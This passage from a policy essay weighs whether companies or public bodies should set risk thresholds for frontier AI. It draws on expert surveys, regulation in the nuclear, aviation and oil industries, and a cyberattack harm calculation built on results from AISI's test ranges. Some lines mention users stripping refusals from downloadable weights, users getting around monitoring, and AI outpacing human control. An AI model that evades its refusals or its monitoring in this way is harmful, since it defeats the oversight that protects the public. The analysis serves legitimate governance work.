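The signatories warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say the world "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

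They do not ask for publicly set thresholds or, as Stan points out, for anyone to slow down now. Any tool for pacing AI would eventually need a trigger, and whoever controlled it would in effect set a threshold. The statement leaves open who that should be. This probably made it easier to sign, since someone who wants companies to keep control of their own thresholds could still want governments to be able to coordinate a slowdown.

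Many of the signatories are senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. The 1,171 signatories also include executives, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

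Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and these differ in how far they go:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI went well beyond the shared text. He described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down".
- Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.
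- Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him and that avoiding catastrophe required much better coordination.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.
- Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would be safe, well governed and in the public interest.

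In these comments, none of the researchers says who should choose an acceptable level of risk. Weidinger comes closest by mentioning the public interest, and Schulman would have the companies begin the work.

Two weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had made a more specific request in a personal manifesto. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted the United States to create a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Unlike the employees' statement, his plan gives a public body real authority over companies, but it is a chief executive's view and can't be taken as the view of his research staff.

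### A survey that asked who should set thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts directly who should set thresholds, though most of those asked were outside the labs. In September and October 2024, researchers at the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, invited 379 experts to take part, and 166 did. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts. The rest went to AI researchers at universities, non-profits and companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

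The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them rated each of the five statements about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
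| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies should set the thresholds was the least popular of all 98. The second least popular was that companies should set them for now and governments should do so later, which is close to the sequence Joseph had hoped for a few months earlier. The respondents were not keen on governments acting alone either.

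Respondents agreed almost unanimously that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey). Only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored higher (1.56). Respondents also feared that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

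The survey provides much less evidence about opinion inside the industry. About 22 per cent of those who gave their sector, or roughly 25 people, worked in the private sector, and many of them may never have worked at a frontier AI company. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements on which private-sector respondents differed most clearly from the others, and none concerns who should set thresholds.

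Those five do suggest that people in industry were less enthusiastic about outside involvement. Private-sector respondents averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. Private-sector respondents were also neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were mildly in favour (0.70). This disagreement is relevant because a public limit on risk would matter most if capability thresholds were derived from it, but the evidence for it comes from very few people.

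The questions may also have shaped the answers. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are. The experts also answered two years ago, before most companies had published a framework.

### Whether lab researchers want society to decide

Many lab employees, including some of the most senior scientists in the field, want governments to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. A few researchers have explained in detail why they want regulation or outside scrutiny. These statements do not show that lab researchers want society to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Joseph's "very strict requirements" would presumably have to include some limit on risk, but neither he nor Shah asked for a public body to choose the acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

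It is also hard to say how common these views are. A petition doesn't show how many of the signers' colleagues read it and declined to sign. Joseph and Shah both accepted invitations from an interviewer who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and researchers who think those risks are exaggerated have less reason to spend hours discussing them. The interviews do show that people with real responsibility inside two of the leading companies see a need for outside control and disagree about its form.

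"Society" also means something different in each case. Joseph spoke of policymakers and regulation. Shah wants expert supervisors who can use their own judgement, plus industry standards, which companies could agree on without public involvement. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the US government, although the effort they want is international. The experts in the survey preferred panels that would include the companies.

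Almost no one proposed asking the public. When Schuett and colleagues asked whose views should inform thresholds, the general public scored 0.66, the lowest of six groups, while academic and research institutions scored 1.43 and AI companies 1.12. Some respondents worried that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute, but that is a better reason to exclude the public from designing tests than from choosing limits.

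## The argument that public bodies should set the limits, and the objections to it

The argument for taking the choice of a risk threshold away from the companies has four steps:

1. A risk threshold contains a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much danger is worth accepting for a model's benefits.
2. Most of the people who bear the risk are neither the company's customers nor its owners.
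3. The company gains from a lenient limit, which lets it release models sooner and spend less on safeguards.
4. The limit should therefore come from a decision-maker who answers to the people at risk.

Most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk. An airline passenger chooses to fly, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help may never have used the model or heard of the company behind it. Koessler and colleagues note that some fields treat a risk as acceptable if the people affected have consented. No AI company could ask everyone whom an epidemic might reach, so a decision by a public body that represents those people is the closest practical substitute for their consent.

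The conclusion also depends on a moral principle not on the list, that people should have some say, at least through a representative, over the risks they face. Someone who rejects the principle might still accept the conclusion on practical grounds, since a decision-maker who bears the consequences of mistakes has more reason to avoid them. Koessler and colleagues give both reasons, calling regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds" and adding that regulators have better incentives than companies whose activities can harm outsiders. They would still rather have companies define thresholds than have none if regulators don't act.

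The argument about incentives predates frontier AI. Norway's petroleum regulations require oil companies to set their own limits on the risk of major accidents. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) analysed this practice using expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. They concluded that limits set by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

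Government departments could set public limits jointly with others. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government, academia and civil society determine thresholds together. It does not count industry associations as independent, because the leading AI developers provide nearly all of their funding. Academics and campaigners are more independent, but nobody elected them either, so such a panel would still need a mandate from an elected government to satisfy the fourth step.

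### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. The expected harm is 100 units, a tenth of which the company would bear through lawsuits and lost business. The company would earn 20 from the release, while society as a whole, including the company, would gain 50.

The company releases the model because it gains 20 and loses 10, but society gains 50 and loses 100, so it would have been better off without the release.

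A second model has the same expected harm but is mainly useful for basic science, which pays its developer little. The company would earn 8 from releasing it, and society would gain 150. The company would lose 2 on balance, so it withholds the model, even though releasing it would leave society 50 better off.

The direction of the error depends on how much of the gain and how much of the harm falls to the company. If it receives a share *b* of society's gain *G* and bears a share *a* of the harm *H*, it releases the model when

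b × G > a × H

whereas society benefits when G > H. A company whose share of the gain exceeds its share of the harm will release some models that it should withhold. A company whose share of the gain is smaller will withhold some that it should release. The first model's developer receives 40 per cent of the gain and bears 10 per cent of the harm, so it would release anything with benefits worth more than a quarter of the harm. The developer of the second receives about 5 per cent of the gain, so it would insist on benefits worth nearly twice the harm.

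Both situations can occur in AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that many benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never bring a company revenue, which would make companies too cautious. But an expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that AI developers are often best placed to capture its benefits.

However, a company can't lose more than it is worth, which is a reason to expect leniency on the most severe harms, the ones safety frameworks deal with. The expected harm of 100 could come from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 10,000. If the company is worth 1,000 and the disaster bankrupts it, its expected loss is 10, which is the tenth assumed above. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the expected harm would be 1,000, but the company's expected loss would still be 10, or a hundredth of the total. Executives who fear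 for their own lives and reputations may be more careful than this calculation implies, but their shareholders have no financial reason to be more careful.

A company also can't control the total risk, however conscientious it is. If ten companies each keep to a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk may be about 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone has to decide on the total and divide it up. American regulators did this for rocket launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three.

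### What happened when oil companies set their own limits

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has companies set their own limits. Its rule *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* requires operators to set upper limits on the risks to their workers, other people and the environment, and to compare their risk analyses with those limits.

The regulator has since questioned whether this works. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, a presentation based on consultants' evaluations, Ersdal, an official at the regulator, described a weak limit as the right choice "from a business perspective". He explained that society often puts more weight on safety than companies do, because an accident usually hurts society more. He also reported that many risk analyses serve to check whether a platform is within its limits when it is already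 clearly well within them. Companies could have spent that effort on finding ways to make the platform safer.

This supports the claim that companies have reason to choose lenient limits, though the presentation doesn't estimate how many accidents stricter limits would have prevented. Norwegian operators must also obey detailed safety laws whatever limits they choose, and the rule forbids them to use a risk calculation to avoid complying with those laws. A company-set limit can do more damage where fewer safety laws apply.

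### How other industries set their limits

Public bodies usually set the limits in other industries. Özcan compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies must demonstrate that their products are safe enough, and government and independent inspectors check them repeatedly.

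After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission's recommendations led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write safety goals. The NRC first said that people living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. It then added numerical goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 1 in 2 million a year.

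The NRC took more than six years to set the goals. It included the task in its action plan of May 1980, published a proposal in February 1982 and issued the final version in August 1986. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explained that the goals were not a binding regulation but had influenced the NRC's decisions, mainly through its guidelines for judging whether existing plants needed new safety measures.

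**British industry.** The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, developed its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. The approach sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom band are low enough to be broadly acceptable. In the middle band, companies may go ahead only if they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

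The consultancy Risktec gives the numbers now in general use for hazardous industries. For members of the public, they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the same numbers that British nuclear regulators use. Workers may face a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000, which HSE chose because it was close to the risk that people in the most dangerous occupations already faced.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. Tolerability means "a willingness by society as a whole to live with a risk" in return for benefits and in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. Some people may still object to having the risk imposed on them. HSE published a draft of its reasoning, received more than 150 responses and revised the text.

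American aviation regulators based their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours on the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, so such failures caused about one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this severity and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion.

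Koessler and colleagues found that regulators commonly set these limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, which may be why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and none of the agencies above worked out its number from a theory of what a life is worth.

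Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) considers this kind of analysis poorly suited to safety decisions where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. It mentions an alternative from climate planning, testing each option against many plausible futures to see how well it holds up, but says that the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

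### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Limits on one person's risk of death don't transfer easily to catastrophes. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, and some tighten these limits faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold rise in deaths, so it allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

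The table compares limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people, using figures collected by Koessler and colleagues. The last row shows the limit set by the imaginary AI company from the first section, which allowed its model to add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack killing at least 1,000 people.

| Activity | Unacceptable yearly chance | Acceptable yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, Britain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
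| Nuclear power, Netherlands | Above 1 in a billion | No separate figure |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Imaginary AI company | Above 1 in 10,000 | No separate figure |

The company's limit matches a level that Britain considers unacceptable for dangerous cargo, and it is 100,000 times looser than the Dutch limit. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a frontier model may serve a billion people, far more than a tunnel does. A defender of the looser limit could argue that these benefits justify it, but at present nobody requires companies to make that argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one company scored zero both for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk and for explaining any departure from the norms of other industries.

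Even the strictest of these limits may be a poor guide if the feared outcome is human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk, notes that individuals may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction, because when one person dies, others live on and have children.

### How much risk from AI the public would accept

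Surveys are one way to find out what people at risk would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians that he helped to run. Of these, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

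A regulator couldn't tell from these answers where to set a limit. A risk of 0.5 per cent is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. People who support the delay may still consider 0.5 per cent far too high, so they aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. The figures also measure different things, since one is the risk of a single flight and the other the risk of a catastrophe affecting everyone. And if half of the respondents refuse a 1 per cent risk even for enormous benefits, the other half may be willing to take it.

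A common objection to public limits is that public opinion on small probabilities is too unstable to base them on. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and their answers can change with the wording of the question.

The objection is a good reason not to set a limit by opinion poll, but the regulators described above didn't do that. They compared the new risk with familiar ones, published a proposal and invited criticism. Surveys can still indicate roughly where public opinion lies. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent, and his survey results would be hard to read as consent to that risk. He uses the results to argue for stricter regulation. They come from one country, so a regulator elsewhere would want its own survey.

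### Whether governments know enough

AI companies know far more than any government about what their models can do and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues add that intelligence agencies know more than the companies about how many groups want to carry out an attack, what resources they have and where society is vulnerable. The imaginary company had to guess how many groups attempt an attack each year, though that number mattered as much to its calculation as the model's abilities. Companies and governments therefore need to share what they know to estimate the risk well, whoever sets the limit.

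The companies' expertise gives them a strong claim to help design the tests, but no special authority over the limit.

A shortage of government staff is a more serious problem. A small group of people can choose a limit through a long consultation, but checking that companies keep to it takes many more experts. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators would have to examine companies' risk estimates case by case, and perhaps produce their own, because companies have an incentive to estimate low. Regulators can shift some of the work to companies by requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, but they still need people who can find its flaws.

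A government that can't yet hire those people could still publish a limit. Companies would then have to explain their decisions in relation to a limit they didn't choose, and outside experts could point out weak explanations. This would fall well short of enforcement, but the American nuclear goals had some influence without being binding.

### Whether politics would produce a better limit

Politicians may set the limits too loosely or too strictly. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a few people will probably decide whether to gamble on transformative AI, and that they may as easily be political leaders as heads of AI companies. Both groups seem unusually willing to take risks, judging by their careers, and political leaders may also feel that competition with other countries leaves them no choice. This is informed speculation, but it counts as much against leaving the decision to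 a president as to a chief executive. The fourth step of the argument requires a decision-maker who is accountable to the people at risk, and a leader who decides in secret because of national rivalry is hardly accountable to them.

The opposite danger is excessive caution. Voters blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but rarely notice a cure its rules delayed. Like the second company in the worked example, the regulator can therefore bear a large share of the blame and receive little of the gain. Koessler and colleagues report that critics of Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. In Australia, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, has called AI-specific regulation a last resort.

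If a common floor is too low, careful companies can still apply stricter limits of their own, though competition may discourage them. But if it is too high, it bars every company from releasing some models that society would have wanted. The floor could at first prohibit only risks that almost everyone considers intolerable, then become stricter as evidence accumulates. This would limit the harm from excessive caution but leave the public less protected in the meantime.

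Independent agencies, published reasons and regular reviews reduce both dangers without removing them. The companies' current thresholds also result from a kind of politics among safety teams, product managers and investors, in which outsiders have no vote.

### Limits that age, and countries that disagree

A limit on risk written into law could stay useful as the technology changes, even though Anthropic revised parts of its first policy within about a year. Those parts were descriptions of abilities, testing intervals and safety margins, which depend on the technology. How much risk of mass death people will tolerate depends on it much less. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, because a regulator can fix the tolerable risk and leave companies free to find better ways of staying below it. Britain's limits for hazardous industries have lasted for decades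 while the factories changed. The American nuclear goal is a fraction of the risk from other accidents, so it becomes stricter as everyday life becomes safer.

A limit on added risk can still become outdated. If AI turns out to be much more beneficial than expected, people may reasonably accept more risk, and if safeguards become cheap, they may demand less risk. A fixed date for reviewing the limit would deal with both changes.

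Disagreement between countries is harder to resolve. In the table above, Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands set very different limits for accidents that kill a thousand people, although the limits cover different activities. Countries also disagree about whether to use numbers. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed seven EU members and found that their criteria and methods differed significantly, and that Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents at all.

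This variety does little harm in the case of a chemical plant, because most victims of an accident would live nearby and could complain to the government that permitted the plant. But an AI company offers its service worldwide, and people anywhere could suffer from an attack that its model made possible. A government that sets a lenient limit to attract AI companies puts people abroad at risk, and they have no vote there. Much like the company in the worked example, that government collects a large share of the gain and bears a small share of the harm.

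The disagreement is therefore a reason for countries to negotiate a common minimum standard. They would not have to agree on everything, because a country with a lower tolerance for risk could set stricter limits at home. Until they reach an agreement, a government that sets a national limit is accountable to only some of the people at risk, though still to more of them than a company that sets its own.

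### Whether a number is the right tool

Some risk specialists doubt that any body, public or private, should set numerical limits. Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed managing offshore oil risks by looking for the safety measures that achieve the most for their cost, without numerical limits. Under this approach a company always has a reason to improve, whereas a limit gives it none once it is comfortably below.

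Ersdal's main concern is how much the analysts know. He suggests testing this by giving the same problem to several teams. If they reach the same answer using whatever methods and data they like, knowledge is strong and a numerical limit works well. If they agree only when someone prescribes the methods, knowledge is moderate. If they can't agree even then, a risk analysis can provide insight and help compare options, but a probability limit means little. For new and unproven technology, he would rely on caution and on designs that can withstand surprises.

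Frontier AI would currently do badly on this test. Estimates of the pace of progress at Anthropic differed greatly depending on how analysts treated the same public data, even though that pace is much easier to measure than the chance of a biological attack.

That is a strong argument against letting a single number decide whether a company may release a model, but a weaker one against public limits. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be when the experts disagree, which is also a value judgement. A public body could express that judgement in words, as the NRC did before it added numbers, or combine an upper limit with a duty to keep reducing the risk, as Britain does. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, has not settled the matter for its own industry. Its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* describes an evaluation that compared four approaches, from general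 principles to detailed requirements, and found advantages and disadvantages in all of them.

### Dividing the work, and where the division could fail

Many proposals divide the work roughly as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A public body decides how much risk is tolerable. A technical body with its own experts turns that limit into tests and checks the results. The company chooses the safeguards and must show that they keep the risk below the limit. This gives each decision to whoever is best placed to make it and leaves the engineering to the companies, where their knowledge is most useful.

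In practice, deciding how to test would involve some of the value judgements. The imaginary company's safeguards were good enough if it assumed that ten groups a year would attempt an attack, but not if it assumed a hundred. A technical body would be deciding how strict the public limit really is when it chose between these assumptions, or when it chose how many false alarms to accept for each real danger it caught. The public body would therefore have to state how cautious the experts should be when the evidence is unclear, as well as how much risk it will tolerate.

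Companies could also appear to meet the limit by producing falsely low risk estimates. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online survey of limits in different fields, warns of regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate between several outside assessors. One might judge how much a model helps someone to conceive a biological attack, another how much it helps them to obtain the agent, and others the later steps. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust their estimate to bring the total below the limit.

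The technical body might not stay independent. It would need access to unreleased models, which the companies control, and experts whom the companies can pay far more. Newman and colleagues want government AI safety institutes, which so far have mainly tested models, to also help determine thresholds. That would give the institutes more influence, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to recommend a limit the company would dislike.

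Finally, companies may treat the limit as a target and stop improving once they reach it. Norway's rule is meant to prevent this by requiring operators to consider further reductions even when they are within their limits. Ersdal reports that this is difficult in practice, because it depends on somebody wanting to find good safety measures, and companies often respond with calculations showing that a measure would not pay for itself. A similar duty for AI companies would probably work only if the technical body could propose specific safeguards and make the company explain why it had not adopted them.

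## How a public limit on risk could be turned into a common test

A public body that had chosen a limit on risk would still have to tell companies which test results put a model over it. Koessler and colleagues recommend defining a risk threshold, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To get from the risk threshold to capability thresholds, analysts trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm and look for the level of ability at which the added risk would exceed the limit.

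That step still needs estimates of harm, which are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability thresholds without determining them. A company might calculate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because it has good reasons to distrust the calculation or because the capability brings large benefits. For now, a risk estimate above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Risk estimates could have more influence on decisions as the methods improve.

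The public body would also have to define what its limit covers. A limit that counts only harm within a year would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. The body must also say whether indirect effects count, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. And it should state the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

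*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the safeguards as well as the model. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the company must stop development until they can.

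The limit on risk connects the two. The imaginary company from the first section had a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its unprotected model would have added 1 in 2,000. Its safeguards therefore had to stop at least four attackers in five. For a model that added 1 in 1,000, they would have to stop nine in ten.

Campos and colleagues suggest having a panel of experts choose the hacking tasks. The panel would judge which tasks a model must complete before it adds ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on those tasks would give some indication of risk.

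### The calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out such a translation in July 2026. They apply the formula from the first section (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to each kind of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. Then they adjust the total for the release condition:

added harm = sum of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

harm under a release condition = s × added harm

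The subscript 1 means with AI, and the subscript 0 means without it. The factor *s* compares a release condition with public access, for which *s* is 1. Anterola and colleagues set it at 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model and remove its refusals. They set it close to 0 for internal use.

They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided this among ten kinds of attack, from mass theft of passwords to the sabotage of critical infrastructure. They then asked what would happen if the public had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assumed that it would increase the number of attempts by between 2 and 20 per cent, depending on the kind of attack. The attacks that would have happened anyway are the same with or without public access, so only the extra ones count.

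The baseline for ransomware attacks on large companies is 50,000 attempts a year, and the model adds a tenth, or 5,000. If 60 per cent of those added attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The other nine kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion.

The 60 per cent comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anterola and colleagues used the share of attempts in which a model completed all 32 steps as the model's chance of success against large companies.

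| Model | Full completions | Added harm per year with public access, for a model with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

The limit was $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5 per cent of $67.9 billion, so a company with a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow.

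They estimate that filtering a public service for dangerous requests would leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers would leave about $0.3 billion. They consider only internal use clearly below the limit, because nobody has measured how well vetting works. An auditor would have to find out how many impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the monitoring and refusals, and whether thieves could take the weights.

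Restricting one model may also only delay the spread of its abilities. AISI found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It cautioned that this might not hold for the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### How much of the result is assumption

Anterola and colleagues describe most of their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. Even the $500 billion, which comes from outside research, has a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the dollar figures scale with it, so the permitted exposure could be from about 0.7 to 7 per cent of public access. Anterola and colleagues chose the division into ten kinds of attack so that it would add up to the total, and they cite no source for the effects of the release conditions.

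They also estimated the chance of success against large companies by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent from the test range. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question. With the lower figure, the added harm from the two kinds of attack on large companies would be about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

The calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders. This matters most for mass fraud and simple malware, which make up nearly three quarters of the total and where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most advanced. Even if defenders offset all of that share, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore draw only one firm conclusion, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in harm a year.

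That conclusion doesn't help much in setting a capability threshold, because it also holds for a model that never completes the test range. Such a model already adds $49.9 billion on these assumptions. If the limit were $1 billion, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been far over it too, and the result on the range would not have affected the decision.

Their numbers can yield a capability threshold if only attacks on large companies count, since the range is supposed to represent those attacks. If all the extra attempts succeeded, they would cause $30 billion of harm a year, so the added harm reaches $1 billion when one attempt in 30 succeeds. This would turn a limit on risk into a limit on a test result, though the threshold would be only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

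The limit and the total are also mismatched, because California's figure applies to the damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total, mostly from small crimes. A typical password theft in the calculation costs $10,000. Only attacks on critical infrastructure and on a whole country's systems cost more than $1 billion each on average. On the same assumptions, public access would add one such attack about every 380 years.

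Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. A public body would have to choose between a limit on everyday crime and a limit on rare disasters, because the two can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

### Whether one success is a good trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company should have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the company would fix the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the range before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues regard the first completions as a real change in what AI can do.

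The proposed rule would have removed an inconsistency in April by requiring both OpenAI and Anthropic to act. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced new safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the range, but the company's policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one lucky run. The interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For two successes in ten attempts, it runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

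However, the requirement changes nothing, because a single success still decides the result. A model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed, so one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent.

One success in a fair test proves that the model can complete the attack, so it is reasonable to act on it. A series of failures is harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

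| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | In 30 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5 per cent, but ten failed attempts are too few to establish that. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of failing all ten.

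The number of attempts therefore determines how strict the rule is. Ten attempts give a 95 per cent chance of catching a model only if its true success rate is about 26 per cent or higher. For the same chance of catching a model with a 5 per cent rate, a test needs 59 attempts, and for the rate of 1 in 30 calculated above it needs 89. Anterola and colleagues chose a trigger of "any success" partly to avoid having to defend a specific rate, but choosing the number of attempts implicitly sets one.

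A better rule would state the highest tolerable success rate openly and make the company show that its model is below it. With a limit of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the company would need 59 attempts in a row to fail. If it planned 93 attempts from the start, it could still pass with one success. The company couldn't pass this test without running enough attempts, whereas under the "any success" rule it improves its chances of passing by testing less.

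Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest attack on a harder AISI network cost about $50 in computing. At that price, 59 attempts would cost about $3,000.

More attempts on the same network reduce the role of luck, but they don't show how the model would do on other networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed one test network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. A standard would need to include several different networks before a success rate could represent companies in general.

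### What else the standard has to fix

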